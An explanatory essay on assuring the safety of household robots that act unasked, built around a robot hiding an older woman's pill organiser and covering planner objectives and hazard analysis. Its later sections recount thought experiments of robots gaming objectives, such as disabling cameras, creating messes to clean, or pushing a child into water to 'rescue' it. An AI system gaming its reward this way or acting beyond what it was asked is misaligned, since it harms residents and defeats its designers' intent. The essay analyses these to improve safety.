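# Safety assurance for household and service robots that act without being asked

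## Robots that act at home without being asked

Household and service robots vacuum floors, fold laundry, clear tables and fetch things in homes and care settings. Almost all wait for an instruction or follow a schedule. Some researchers are now building robots that choose their own chores by watching how a household runs and predicting what the people in it will need next. Safety assurance means giving grounds for confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a robot that moves among people, the obvious hazards to rule out are collisions, falls and trapped fingers. A robot that chooses its own chores can avoid all of these and still do harm by doing a chore it should have left alone.

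Suppose an older woman who walks with a frame keeps her pill organiser, a plastic box with a compartment for each day of the week, on the kitchen table, where she sees it at breakfast. Her partner has a half-finished jigsaw spread out in the living room, and a grandchild visits. All three count as residents, a term that covers anyone who lives in the space, stays there or receives care there, whether or not they own the robot. One morning the robot clears the kitchen table, puts the organiser in a cupboard and shuts the door. Nobody asked it to do this, either directly or through a schedule, so it is an unrequested action.

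### One chore, three faults

The robot might have failed by dropping the organiser and scattering a week of tablets over the floor, or by stopping halfway and leaving the box on the counter. Either failure would lower its measured success rate.

The robot might also have done the chore dangerously, for example by swinging an arm across the older resident as she reached for her walking frame, or by stopping in the gap she needs to get through. People who test robots for collisions and pinching look for such hazards.

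Now suppose everything went right, so the gripper closed gently, the box arrived upright, and the robot came near nobody. At breakfast the organiser is not on the table, and the older resident forgets her tablets. Or she remembers them, lets go of the frame and stretches up to the cupboard. The robot succeeded at a task nobody wanted, and neither of the usual checks would detect a problem, because the success rate goes up and there was no contact to measure. The harm comes hours later as a missed dose or a fall, which looks more like an ordinary accident of old age than something a robot did. The harm also doesn't have to be an injury. If the robot sweeps the jigsaw into its box, the partner loses several evenings of work.

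Better engineering reduces failures and dangerous movements. It does not by itself prevent a robot from successfully doing something nobody wanted, and it probably makes this more frequent, since people are more likely to leave a robot unsupervised if it rarely drops things.

### From camera to cupboard

A robot that acts at home without being asked typically has four layers of software, though designers divide the work differently. When the robot makes a mistake, it helps to know which layer the mistake came from. Perception uses camera images to estimate what is in the room and where, such as a table, a small plastic box, a person or a cupboard. The planner chooses a sequence of actions, such as going to the table, grasping the box and opening the cupboard, to maximise or minimise a quantity called the objective. A learned movement model, a neural network trained on examples of physical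 tasks, converts each action into motions of the arms and hands. Motor control drives the joints so that the body follows those motions without falling over.

In *Helix*, Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, describes a slow network called System 2 that interprets the scene and the goal, and a fast one called System 1 that turns the result into movement 200 times a second. The successor model, described in *Introducing Helix 02*, adds a System 0 beneath these for balance and whole-body motion. Figure trained System 0 on more than 1,000 hours of human movement data and through trial and error in simulation. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

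In the cupboard case, every layer of the robot can work as its designers intended. The robot may even have recognised the box as a pill organiser. It could also have the dexterity to handle it, since Figure reports that Helix 02, which has touch sensors and cameras in its palms, can pick out individual pills. The mistake was in the objective, which valued a clear table but gave no weight to keeping the organiser in sight at breakfast. Inspecting only the robot's movements therefore means inspecting the wrong layer. Designs like Helix 02 may also make the objective harder to inspect, because a single network connects every sensor to every actuator, leaving fewer places where a person could see what the robot is about to do.

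### Levels of initiative

Researchers have used "proactive" for robots that time a handover well, volunteer information, or lay the table unasked. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, classify these robots by what information they lack. A robot's policy $\pi^r$, the rule by which it picks its next action, can depend on up to four things: the person's current goal $g_t$, the person's way of acting toward that goal $\pi^h$, the present state of the home $s_t$, and the history of what everyone has done so far $\xi_{0:t-1}$. Removing the first two, one at a time, gives three levels.

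- Reactive assistance (level 0), $\pi^r(g_t, \pi^h, s_t, \xi_{0:t-1})$. The robot knows the goal and how the person will behave. The partner tells it exactly which plates go into the dishwasher and leaves the room.
- Collaborative proactive assistance (level 1), $\pi^r(g_t, s_t, \xi_{0:t-1})$. The robot knows the goal only. It knows that the table needs laying for dinner, but has to work out from past dinners whether the partner will start with the glasses or the cutlery.
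- Unprompted proactive assistance (level 2), $\pi^r(s_t, \xi_{0:t-1})$. The robot knows neither. Nobody has told it anything, and it has only the kitchen in front of it and its record of earlier days.

Level 2, or unprompted assistance, is help in which the robot receives no goal and chooses one from what it has observed. Patel and Chernova think that exact knowledge of the goal is realistic only in industrial settings with concrete, repetitive tasks, such as multi-step assembly. If that is right, most household requests already fall somewhere between the levels. Owners of NEO, a home robot sold by 1X, can give it specific commands such as emptying the dishwasher, but New Atlas also lists commands as loose as "organize the entryway". If a resident asks for a tidy kitchen, the robot has to decide whether her medicine organiser is clutter, and it may remove the organiser although she never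 asked it to. A robot can therefore take unrequested actions during a requested chore, so a company can have this problem even if it doesn't sell unprompted assistance.

A robot that acts without being asked has to find its own goal. Patel and Chernova divide this task into grounding (working out which goals lie behind the actions the robot has watched), anticipation (predicting which goal comes next, and when) and planning (choosing the actions that should bring residents the most benefit for the least effort). Existing methods simplify the task in one of two ways. In some, the robot guesses the resident's current goal from her last few actions and helps her finish it. This approach needs a ready-made list of possible goals, and the robot cannot prepare her eight o'clock coffee before she has started making it. In others, the robot ignores goals, learns which object the resident usually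 moves at which time, and moves it for her.

The second approach could lead the robot to put the organiser in the cupboard. Suppose the older resident does this herself on Saturdays before the grandchild arrives, to keep the tablets out of the child's reach. The robot has seen the organiser go into the cupboard on several Saturday mornings but does not know why. In Patel and Chernova's formalism, the reason is part of a hidden state, which includes hunger, tiredness, other people and outside events. The robot cannot observe this state and can only average over it. One Saturday the grandchild has a cold and does not visit. The robot still predicts that the organiser will go into the cupboard and puts it there, and the older resident, who did not move it herself, does not know where it is.

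### Why anyone wants this

The case for unprompted assistance is that instructing a robot is itself work. Someone has to notice that the laundry basket is full, decide that it matters, remember to tell the robot and specify what to do. Patel and Chernova cite Allison Daminger's *The cognitive dimension of household labor* (2019) on the burden of handing out tasks. They also cite user research by Pan and colleagues (2025), in which people preferred robots that learned their habits by observation to robots that needed constant instruction. They argue that only unprompted assistance, of the three levels, relieves the resident of delegating altogether. This seems right, if incomplete. The older resident may be worse off with a robot that needs ten instructions before breakfast than with no robot.

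This is weaker evidence that users want robots to be proactive, because a person can want a robot to learn where the mugs go without wanting it to move them on its own initiative. The idea that an ideal helper sees what needs doing and does it comes from *Nanny Families* (2019), Eldén and Anving's study of nannies and au pairs in Sweden. A nanny who finds a pill organiser on the breakfast table probably knows why it is there, and the family can reprimand her if she makes a mistake. Evidence about what families value in a nanny applies to a robot only to the extent that the robot shares that understanding.

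### What robots do in homes today

Most robots that households own are simple. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) describe vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers as limited systems already in use, and the humanoids that might tidy a home as prototypes. Humanoid shipments are growing fast, from about 2,500 in 2024 to a projected total of around 82,000 in 2026, but few of these machines go to homes. Barclays estimates that 90% of the 15,000 humanoids deployed in 2025 went to industrial settings, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

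The best data on household skill come from Figure, which published results for a new model, Helix 2.5, in September 2026. The company had its robot tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) sets out the rules. In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each. It had three minutes to fold a towel so that the four corners met to within an inch. Figure fixed the grading before the trials, used the same version of the model for each task in every home, and gave no partial credit. A run counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

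Figure's robot completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. A version given the same task training but not pretrained on Figure's large collection of recordings of human behaviour completed about 9% (Леви gives 8.3%). These are the company's own numbers, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed. Market Business News reports that Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

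For the pill organiser, the 56% success rate is less informative than it looks, because the other 44% includes both robots that ran out of time and robots that somebody had to stop from hurting a person. The experimenters also chose every task, so the results could not include a robot successfully doing something nobody wanted. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* explains that tidying is difficult for a robot because objects are in unpredictable places, paths between furniture are narrow, soft things deform and some jobs need both hands. These are difficulties of movement, which are separate from the difficulty of deciding whether a half-finished jigsaw is a mess.

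Other measures have the same gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assesses robots on household tasks by reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new surroundings, all of which take the task as given. Rachman and colleagues note that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. That is a good argument for caution about reliability, but the trip to the cupboard would count among the 9,900 movements that went as intended.

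Tau Robotics already offers cleaning by humanoid robots in San Francisco for $30 an hour, in an invitation-only pilot open to 1,000 households, CBS News reports. Remote technicians supervise the robots and make most of the choices. "It doesn't know where to vacuum," the company's chief executive, Alexander Koch, said of the robot. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, told CBS News that a heavy robot could fall over, thrash as it gets up, or pinch someone who tries to lift it. These dangers all come from movement, as one would expect while a person still decides what gets cleaned.

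1X's NEO comes closer to a robot that lives with its owner. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, announced it at $20,000, or $499 a month, with US deliveries planned for 2026. Owners request work by giving it a list of chores and a time, or by telling it what to do on the spot, and they can book a company employee to guide it remotely through anything it has not learned. The announcement comes closest to describing unprompted help in a line about moving around the home to "provide help where needed". Jang and colleagues write that NEO can fetch items, open the door to guests and turn off the lights at night from the first day. They do not make clear whether it waits for a command before turning off the lights, which would matter to someone who uses a walking frame to get to the bathroom in the dark.

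It is doubtful that any customer has a NEO. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that when the Wall Street Journal spent a day with the robot in October 2025, it completed no task on its own and a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything. 1X (2026) announced in April 2026 that its factory had started production and was sending robots to its own laboratory and to internal home testing, with the first customer shipments planned for later that year. The Czech technology site SMARTmania says employees had priority for robots from the first weeks of production and took them home to try out. In late September 2026, Market Business News was still describing pre-orders and company plans. None of these accounts records a delivery to a paying customer.

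The Roborock Saros Z70, a robot vacuum cleaner that went on sale in 2025, may be the product that comes closest to moving belongings on its own judgement. It has a folding arm that lifts light objects such as socks off the floor. The owner starts or schedules the cleaning run, but the robot selects which objects to pick up.

Full unprompted assistance, in which a robot watches a household for weeks and then starts rearranging things, has so far been tested only in simulation. Patel and Chernova tested their own method and earlier ones in three simulated households with simulated residents. The robot could only move objects from place to place, but that is enough to hide a pill organiser. Even in these simulations, some earlier methods made more work for the resident than they saved. Patel and Chernova describe long studies with real people as costly and risky, but they want such studies done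 to check whether their simulated residents behave realistically.

News coverage of Figure, Tau and 1X describes no accident that began with a robot putting something away unasked. This is weak evidence of safety, because news reports don't track incidents systematically and hardly any robots have yet had the opportunity to cause such an accident. If a robot put away someone's medicine and they missed a dose, their medical notes would probably record the missed dose without mentioning the robot.

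Assurance is defined "for a stated use", so evidence from one use may not support another. Figure's trials offer some grounds for confidence about a robot that folds towels when told to, in a house it has never seen, with people ready to intervene. Tau's pilot concerns cleaning while a technician watches. For the older resident's kitchen, the stated use would be a robot choosing its own chores, with nobody watching, in a home where one person manages her own medicine and a child sometimes visits. A higher folding rate or a softer gripper would be little evidence that the robot is safe for that use.

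## Writing down what the robot optimises

A robot that picks its own chores still has an objective, and anyone judging whether the robot is safe in the older resident's kitchen has to find that objective first. It is often spread across several places. Part of it may be a quantity that the planner minimises, part the error that a neural network learned to reduce during training, and part a sentence in a language model's instructions or the confidence level above which the robot acts. A written account of the objective should include all of these, even the ones that no designer would call an objective.

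Most of these numbers are proxies, measurable quantities such as minutes saved that stand in for what residents want. A proxy works as long as it rises and falls with how well the robot meets the residents' wishes. Designers can catch many bad proxies by checking whose time or effort is counted and what is given zero weight. Anything with zero weight has no effect on the robot's plan, however much it matters to someone. Five kinds of objective cover most of what researchers have proposed for robots that tidy and fetch.

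### Seconds per task

The simplest objective is to minimise the time or energy that a task takes. A planner receives the task as a condition, such as "nothing on the dining table", and looks for the quickest or least energy-intensive way to meet it. *Anticipatory Planning* (Dhakal, Talukder and Stein, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to clear a table with a plate on it. The quickest solution is to put the plate on the desk. The planner scores each plan by adding a fixed amount for every time the robot picks something up or puts it down, and an amount that increases with the distance it travels. The score doesn't include the inconvenience to anyone who wanted to use the desk.

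This objective gives an idle robot no reason to act, because doing nothing takes no time. It affects the robot's behaviour only once something else has selected a chore. Suppose the robot has learned that somebody wipes the kitchen table every evening, and has taken over the job. Wiping around the pill organiser takes an extra 20 seconds, and carrying it to the cupboard would take 30. The robot leaves the organiser on the table, which is the right outcome, but only because moving it would take longer. If carrying it to the cupboard took 10 seconds, the robot would put it away.

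### The cost of the next task

Dhakal and colleagues wanted robots to stop making work for themselves. Their method, anticipatory planning, adds the expected cost of whatever task comes next:

$$s_g^* = \arg\min_{s_g' \in G_\tau}\Big[\,V_{s_g'}(s_0) + \sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,V_{\tau'}(s_g')\Big]$$

Here $s_0$ is the present state of the home, and $G_\tau$ is the set of states in which the current task $\tau$ is done. The first term, $V_{s_g'}(s_0)$, is the cost of getting from the present state to a state $s_g'$ in that set. The sum is the total cost of all possible next tasks $\tau'$ starting from $s_g'$, each weighted by its probability $P(\tau')$. Computing the sum exactly requires solving every possible next task from every candidate end state, so a neural network learns in advance to estimate it.

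With this objective, the robot puts the organiser away. Suppose there is a 75% chance that its next task is wiping the same table. Leaving the organiser there adds 20 seconds tonight and an expected 15 seconds next time, or 35 in total, while putting it away adds 30 seconds tonight and nothing later.

The formula has a second version for a robot that has no task at all, which Dhakal and colleagues call preparation:

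$$s_{prep}^* = \arg\min_{s \in S} V_{A.P.}(s)$$

$V_{A.P.}$ is the expected cost of the next task, and $S$ is every arrangement the home could be in. The formula encourages unrequested action because it no longer counts the robot's own effort. Any chance of having to wipe the table later, however small, is enough to make the organiser go to the cupboard. The formula also gives the robot no reason to prefer a small rearrangement to a large one.

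The measured savings come from simulation. Dhakal and colleagues ran 32,000 tasks in a two-dimensional world of coloured blocks, where anticipatory planning cut the average plan cost by 5%, or 11% when the robot could prepare first. In *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments*, Talukder, Arnob and Stein (2024) applied the method to 500 simulated homes with 20 tasks in each.

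| Planner | Average cost per task, simulated homes | Average cost per task, simulated restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Current task only | 260.1 | 1139.1 |
| Anticipatory | 246.1 | 780.6 |
| Preparation, then current task only | 155.7 | 727.9 |
| Preparation, then anticipatory | 154.5 | 654.7 |

In the homes, foresight during a task saved 5.38%, while adding preparation, which the robot does without being asked, raised the saving to 40.6%. Nearly all of that came from preparation, since a robot with no foresight did almost as well when it was allowed to rearrange the house first.

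That 40.6% probably overstates what a real household would gain. The simulated homes start with objects in more or less random places, so the robot has plenty to improve. In a real home, people have already put most things where they are for a reason, and more of the robot's remaining savings would come from undoing those choices. Talukder and colleagues also assume that the robot knows which tasks it may receive and how likely each one is, an assumption they say may not always hold.

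Follow-up work has refined the savings without changing whose costs are counted. *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (Dhakal, Nguyen, Silver and colleagues, 2024) had the robot consider exactly how it arranges things inside a cabinet, so that it can easily get them out again. This cut average plan cost by 16.7% in the cabinet tests and by 32.7% in a second set of rearrangement problems.

Talukder, Phillips and Stein (2026), in *Courteous Anticipation*, come closer to what the older resident needs. They point out that a robot using the original formula is selfish, because it saves its own future time and may leave a mess for others. Their version sums the expected cost of the next task over every robot in the building. In simulated homes with two robots, the courteous planner's total cost was 10.4% lower than that of a planner that considered only the current task, and 4.5% lower than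 that of a selfish one. In a simulated restaurant, they also included a cleaning robot with no tasks of its own. After every two tasks by the other robots, it had 100 seconds to do whatever would help them most. It washed dishes, and the average task cost fell from 507 seconds to 263.

The "others" in this formula are all robots. A designer could add a term for the older resident, but the network learned to estimate each robot's costs from a planner that solved that robot's possible tasks in simulation. Nobody has a planner that reproduces how a woman with a walking frame looks for her tablets, so the network could not learn her costs in the same way.

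In one of their side experiments, a robot that got stuck could interrupt an idle one for help, and courteous robots outperformed selfish ones only when the designers set a penalty for interrupting. With no penalty, the courteous and selfish robots did about equally well (246 and 244 seconds per task). With a penalty of 300 seconds per interruption, the courteous robots needed 352 seconds and the selfish ones 399.

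### What the resident usually does next

Other researchers leave the robot's time out of the objective and train the robot to predict what the resident will do. *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (Patel, Prakash and Chernova, 2023) describes SLaTe-PRO, a system that observes a household for 60 days. Every ten minutes it records where each object is and, when it can tell, what the resident is doing. One network compresses each change into a short list of numbers, a second predicts the next list from the history and the time of day, and a third converts that prediction into probabilities for where each object will be. If the resident will probably move a bowl from the shelf to the table within half an hour, the robot moves it there first.

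The training sets the objective, which is to reduce the networks' error in predicting locations and activities. The robot then acts on the predictions. On three simulated households, SLaTe-PRO reached an F1 score of 0.57, against 0.43 for an earlier system. F1 combines the share of predicted moves that happened with the share of actual moves that the system predicted, and a perfect score is 1. SLaTe-PRO scored 0.97 for toothpaste, which one simulated resident used within a few minutes of the same time each day, and 0.43 for objects used irregularly.

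An F1 score counts a misplaced fork and a misplaced pill organiser as one error each. Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that their model does not represent an object's state, such as whether a plate is clean. This could matter a lot for the organiser, because putting it away after breakfast may be harmless if today's compartment is empty but would hide a dose if that compartment is still full.

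STREAK, published by Bartoli, Doğan and Leite in 2025, is designed for households whose habits change over time. As Patel and Chernova describe it, STREAK predicts the next arrangement from the current one alone and limits how much each new round of training can change what the model learned before. *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another system, which uses a lightweight model to predict the object a resident will use next and consults a language model only when that prediction is uncertain.

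Patel and Chernova's own method, GAP, puts goals back between the observations and the actions. It works in five steps.

1. A language model reads the log of who moved what and keeps a list of goals, each with a name and a description, such as making a cereal or oatmeal breakfast. It can create, change and merge goals, and it labels stretches of each day with them.
2. For each goal, the software builds a task graph, a map of the object movements that usually make up the goal, with the likely order and timing.
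3. During the day, the robot keeps many competing guesses about which goals are in progress. Each thing the resident does makes some guesses more likely. If she exactly undoes something the robot did, the guesses that had favoured it lose weight.
4. A second network forecasts which goal comes next, and when it will start.
5. The planner proposes placements that serve the current or the forecast goal and drops those below a confidence threshold. It favours placements that come at the right moment, after any earlier step they depend on, and that residents have tended to accept.

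GAP did better than SLaTe-PRO and STREAK when simulated residents reacted to the robot. It also adds a new source of error, because the language model's label for a movement determines when the robot will repeat it. For example, the older resident puts the organiser away before her grandchild visits. If the model labels this as clearing up after breakfast, the robot might put it away every day.

The acceptance estimate should help, since GAP learns from how often a resident builds on a placement rather than undoing it. But this works only if residents reverse the placements they dislike. The older resident may be unable to reach the shelf or may have forgotten the tablets, so the robot would get no signal that she objects.

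### Room for the robot

A home can also be easier or harder for a robot to drive around in. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Rearrange Indoor Scenes for Human-Robot Co-Activity*, argue that better planning cannot get a wide machine through a narrow gap, so the furniture should move. Their software computes new layouts, which somebody would then have to carry out. It minimises

$$\sum_{s} H_s + \beta \sum_i I_i$$

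subject to the rule that no two pieces of furniture overlap. $H_s$ is the human term. It rises when furniture that belongs together, like a bed and a nightstand, ends up at a distance or angle that is unusual in a large collection of model homes. $I_i$ is the robot term, which falls as the robot gains open floor and places from which it can reach things. The constant $\beta$ sets how much of one to trade for the other. For an office with known jobs, they add a further term for how far the robot has to travel.

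Across 154 test rooms, the robot gained on average 14% more accessible space and 30% more objects within reach. Eleven people then rated seven of the rooms before and after. Two rooms got significantly worse ratings, one because a bed faced an odd way and the other because a chair was trapped behind a desk. Wang and colleagues infer that people found the other five acceptable because their ratings did not change significantly. This is weak evidence with only eleven raters, especially since the rearranged rooms tended to score slightly lower.

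The human term encodes how furniture usually stands in other people's homes, not what a particular resident needs. The objective accounts for the robot's width, using the radius of its base plus a safety margin, but not for the width of a walking frame. If the older resident leans on an armchair halfway to the bathroom, the optimiser still treats it as an obstacle with a typical distance from the nearest table. Someone could add a term for her, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that arranged hospital rooms to reduce patient falls. The layout that suited a small robot did not fully suit a larger one, so a household that replaces its robot might have its furniture moved again.

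### What a tidy home looks like

A robot could instead aim for a home that people would call tidy. *Housekeep* (2022), a benchmark built on this idea, uses human judgements about where objects go in tidy and untidy houses to test whether a simulated robot can find misplaced objects and put them away without instructions. The robot tested relied on a large language model for common sense. It could handle new objects, but its overall success rate was low even with sensor information that a real robot would not have.

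The pill organiser is a hard case for this objective because most people would probably say, with some justification, that medicine belongs in a cupboard, particularly in a house that a child visits. A language model trained on what people write is likely to give the same answer. But general judgements about tidy kitchens don't include the older resident's reason for keeping the organiser on the table, so the robot would have to learn her preferences from her.

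More recent systems use language models differently. GAP uses one to name and sort the goals behind what a household already does, not to judge whether the kitchen looks tidy. Patel and Chernova also gave a language model up to 14 days of activity and asked it directly where the resident would put things next, but this did much worse than GAP. General knowledge of homes seems to be a poor substitute for a record of the particular home, at least with the small model they used.

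### Counting what the household gains

None of these five objectives measures whether the household is better off. Patel and Chernova propose a measure that would. Let $\xi$ be everything that happens in a day with the robot, and $\xi'$ the same day as it would have gone without it. $V$ is the total value of the goals that the resident achieves, with or without help, $C_h$ is the cost of her own actions and $C_r$ the cost of the robot's. Then

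$$\Delta V = V(\xi) - V(\xi')$$

$$\Delta C = \big[C_h(\xi) + C_r(\xi)\big] - \big[C_h(\xi') + C_r(\xi')\big]$$

and the robot's net value is $\Delta V - \Delta C$. A robot can earn credit by doing something the resident would have had to do, by getting something done that would otherwise have gone undone, or by freeing her time for something she values more. It loses credit when she has to undo its work.

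This definition is about right, and much better than seconds saved by the robot. But it is hard to use, because the day without the robot never happens, and after a few months nobody can say with confidence how it would have gone. The formula also covers only one person. In a house with three residents, someone must decide whether ten minutes saved for the partner makes up for five lost by the older resident.

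The larger problem is the cost function. Patel and Chernova write that the cost of an action could include physical effort, preference and enjoyment, and that it is personal and hard to measure. They treat learning it as an open problem. In their tests they give every action the same cost, except that they add an unspecified amount when the resident has to recover from something the robot misplaced. Because that amount varies between people and tasks, they report the number of disrupted actions separately. That is a sensible choice for comparing methods in simulation. If a robot used equal costs to decide what to do in a real home, its score could leave out harm in several ways.

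The most obvious problem with weighting every action equally is that reaching for a high shelf with one hand off a walking frame counts the same as picking up a spoon. Sparing someone twenty small tasks then outweighs preventing one near fall. Equal weighting also treats pleasures as work, so a robot that finished the partner's jigsaw while he slept would be credited with saving him several hundred actions.

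A single confidence threshold has the same effect. Say a correct move saves the resident $b$ and a wrong one costs her $w$. Acting is worthwhile when the probability $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,w, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{w}{b+w}$$

A threshold of 0.8 therefore assumes that a mistake does four times as much harm as a success does good. This may be reasonable for a fork. But if hiding the organiser does a thousand times as much harm as putting it away does good, the robot should be more than 99.9% sure before it acts, and a single threshold of 0.8 for every object lets it act when it is only 80% sure.

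### The organiser over a month

Suppose the robot takes 30 seconds to put the organiser in the cupboard, which saves 20 seconds of wiping on each of the next 30 days. The older resident leaves it there after use because carrying it back while using her frame is awkward. On half the mornings she can't remember where it is and searches for 60 seconds. On two mornings, with no organiser on the table to remind her, she takes no tablets.

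| What the account counts | Result over 30 days |
|---|---|
| The robot's time | 570 seconds saved |
| The resident's actions, all at equal cost | 6 actions saved |
| The robot's and the resident's time, added together | 330 seconds lost |
| The resident's time and her medicine | 900 seconds lost, 2 doses missed |

The robot's score rises because it wipes faster. But even before counting the tablets, the household loses unless a second of the robot's time is worth more than one and a half seconds of hers. Patel and Chernova note that researchers often set the robot's cost to zero, in which case its 570 seconds don't count.

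The second row is the strangest, because counting only actions makes her missed medicine look like help. On an ordinary morning, fetching the organiser counts as one action whether or not she has to hunt for it. On the two mornings when she forgets her medicine, she doesn't fetch the organiser, fill a glass or put the glass in the sink, so she performs three fewer actions each time.

The full formula would account for this, because taking her tablets is a goal with a value and $\Delta V$ would fall. But somebody has to supply that value. Missing a vitamin tablet may not matter, while missing a blood thinner could matter a great deal, and the box looks the same either way. In Patel and Chernova's simulation, residents get annoyed and move things back, but they never forget their pills and they keep the same goals whatever the robot does, so the change in value is close to zero by construction.

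### Why adding terms does not finish the job

A penalty for moving the pill organiser is worth having and would prevent this particular accident, but it covers only one object. The robot could still stack the newspapers in front of the organiser, or put away the reading glasses that the older resident needs to see which day it is.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues described the general problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), using an imaginary cleaning robot. Asked to move a box across a room, the robot may knock over a vase in its way, because its objective covers only the box. The designers can add a term for the vase, but a room contains too many things to list, and anything they leave out is implicitly given a value of zero. Penalising change in general avoids the need for a list, but creates other difficulties.

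"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also gives examples of terms that are included in the objective but still go wrong. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut off its cameras, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. If designers notice that a robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach and reward it for using bleach, it could pour the bleach down the drain. Each measure tracks good cleaning until a robot starts to optimise it. A household version would be a robot that earns credit for every object it returns to its place, and gains by putting things where someone is sure to move them.

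Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, give the example of a robot nanny that scores 0.5 when a child has been rescued from water and −0.2 while the child is in the water. Each value looks reasonable alone, but together they mean that a robot confident in its swimming would gain 0.3 by pushing a dry child in and pulling it out again.

Yun and colleagues try to remove the robot's incentive to push a rescued child back into the water and save it again. They score the whole sequence of events, so that the robot is blamed for harm it caused. Under one of their rules, doing this scores −0.1, which removes the incentive. But an honest rescue scores 0 under the same rule, which is also the robot's score while it stands on the bank with the child still in the water. They conclude that none of the rules they examined has all the properties they wanted, and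 that responsibility is hard to capture with standard utility methods.

These are thought experiments, and a household robot with a modest planner is unlikely to discover most of these tricks. The terms missing from the objective seem the more pressing worry, because a robot doesn't need sophisticated planning to hide the organiser.

### A short list of permitted chores

However, a robot may not need a complete objective if it can do very little. A machine that is only allowed to vacuum the floor and empty the dishwasher doesn't need a value for the pill organiser, because none of its permitted actions involve one. Its designers can think through two chores, but they probably can't think through everything a household cares about. Most robots people own today work this way.

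How well this holds up depends on how the list is written, because a chore's name leaves many outcomes open. In the anticipatory planning formula, a task is a set of acceptable end states, and the robot still uses the objective to choose among them. In the courteous planning study, a simulated robot asked to clear a TV stand moved a bowl from it to the sofa when it considered only the current task. A list that permits "clear the kitchen table" would allow everything that went wrong with the organiser. Even when emptying the dishwasher, the robot has to choose a shelf, and it may choose one the older resident can't reach.

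A safer list covers objects and places as well as chores, and specifies what the robot must leave alone. The entry for the kitchen table might allow the robot to wipe only the clear parts, which would leave some crumbs under the organiser. With a list like this, the objective affects only less important choices, such as which plate to lift first. Unprompted help also loses much of its appeal, because someone has to notice and deal with anything that isn't on the list. For a household where one person manages her own medicine, that looks like a good trade until robots get much better at learning what people care about.

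## Identifying the harms and the rules that apply

Whoever decides which chores a robot is permitted to do needs to know how each chore could harm the people in the house. Engineers call the work of finding this out hazard analysis. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. Engineers often start by going through the robot part by part and asking what happens if each one breaks. This identifies hazards such as batteries that catch fire and grippers that pinch, but it misses harm the robot could cause when nothing has broken, such as by putting a pill organiser in a cupboard where its owner may not find it.

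### Four questions about each action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a better fit. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) treats an accident as a loss of control that can happen even when every component works. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as a broken hip or a missed dose, and the conditions in the home that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what. In the older resident's home, the planner sends commands to the robot's limbs, the cameras send information back, and the residents can instruct or stop the robot. When the robot acts without an instruction from the residents, the planner relies entirely on its own model of the home.

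For each action the planner can command, the analyst then asks whether harm could follow if the robot does it, doesn't do it, does it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. These are rough answers for three chores that a robot does without being asked.

| Action | Done | Not done | Mistimed | Stopped too soon or continued too long | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
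| Moving the walking frame | The older resident reaches for it and falls | The grandchild has pushed it away, and it stays out of reach | The robot takes it as she starts to stand | The frame blocks a doorway, or the robot keeps hold while she pulls | High | Medium |
| Discarding leftovers | She loses the lunch she was counting on | Someone eats spoiled food | The plate goes before she has finished | Food sits out on the counter, or the robot empties the whole shelf | Low for a lost lunch, high for food poisoning | High for a lost lunch, low for food poisoning |
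| Shutting a door | She has to let go of her frame to open it | The grandchild gets to the stairs | The door closes on someone walking through | The door stands half open in her path, or the robot keeps pushing against fingers | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements about this one household. The likelihoods come from ordinary risk assessment, since STPA doesn't require them. This makes STPA useful here, because nobody has accident statistics for robots that choose their own chores.

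Each bad answer becomes a sentence precise enough to design against, such as "the robot moves the walking frame out of the older resident's reach while she is sitting down". Reversing that sentence gives the constraint that the frame must stay within her reach while she is sitting. The last step is to ask why the planner might break the constraint. It might wrongly infer that she has gone to bed, or fail to recognise the frame when it is folded. Or, as with the organiser on Saturdays, it might have copied a habit without the reason, after watching the partner wheel the frame into the hall to vacuum. A better camera could help the robot recognise the folded frame, but it would not stop the robot from copying the habit.

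The "not done" column is easy to skip for chores nobody gave the robot, but it matters once people rely on the robot to do them. Leaving such a chore undone is no fault on the robot's first day. But suppose the robot has put the frame back beside the armchair every evening for six months, and the partner has stopped checking. The first evening the robot doesn't do it is more dangerous than any evening before it arrived. Because this reliance creates an unwritten duty, even helpful unrequested actions call for care.

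The likelihood of harm also depends on how often the robot decides to act. Suppose moving the frame ends in a near fall once in 200 times. If the partner asks for it once a month, that is one near fall in about 17 years. If the robot does it unasked twice a day, it is one every 100 days. A risk estimate for this kind of robot therefore needs to include how often it will act unasked. A software update can change that frequency without any mechanical change, for example by lowering the confidence the robot needs before it acts.

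### Harms other than a blow

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies of humanoid safety published between 2021 and 2025. It finds that most concentrate on physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and that fewer deal with cybersecurity, standards, or social and ethical effects. Physical injury deserves a lot of attention, but a robot that acts without being asked may cause it by changing the room. For example, a rug that the robot straightens can catch the feet of a walking frame an hour later.

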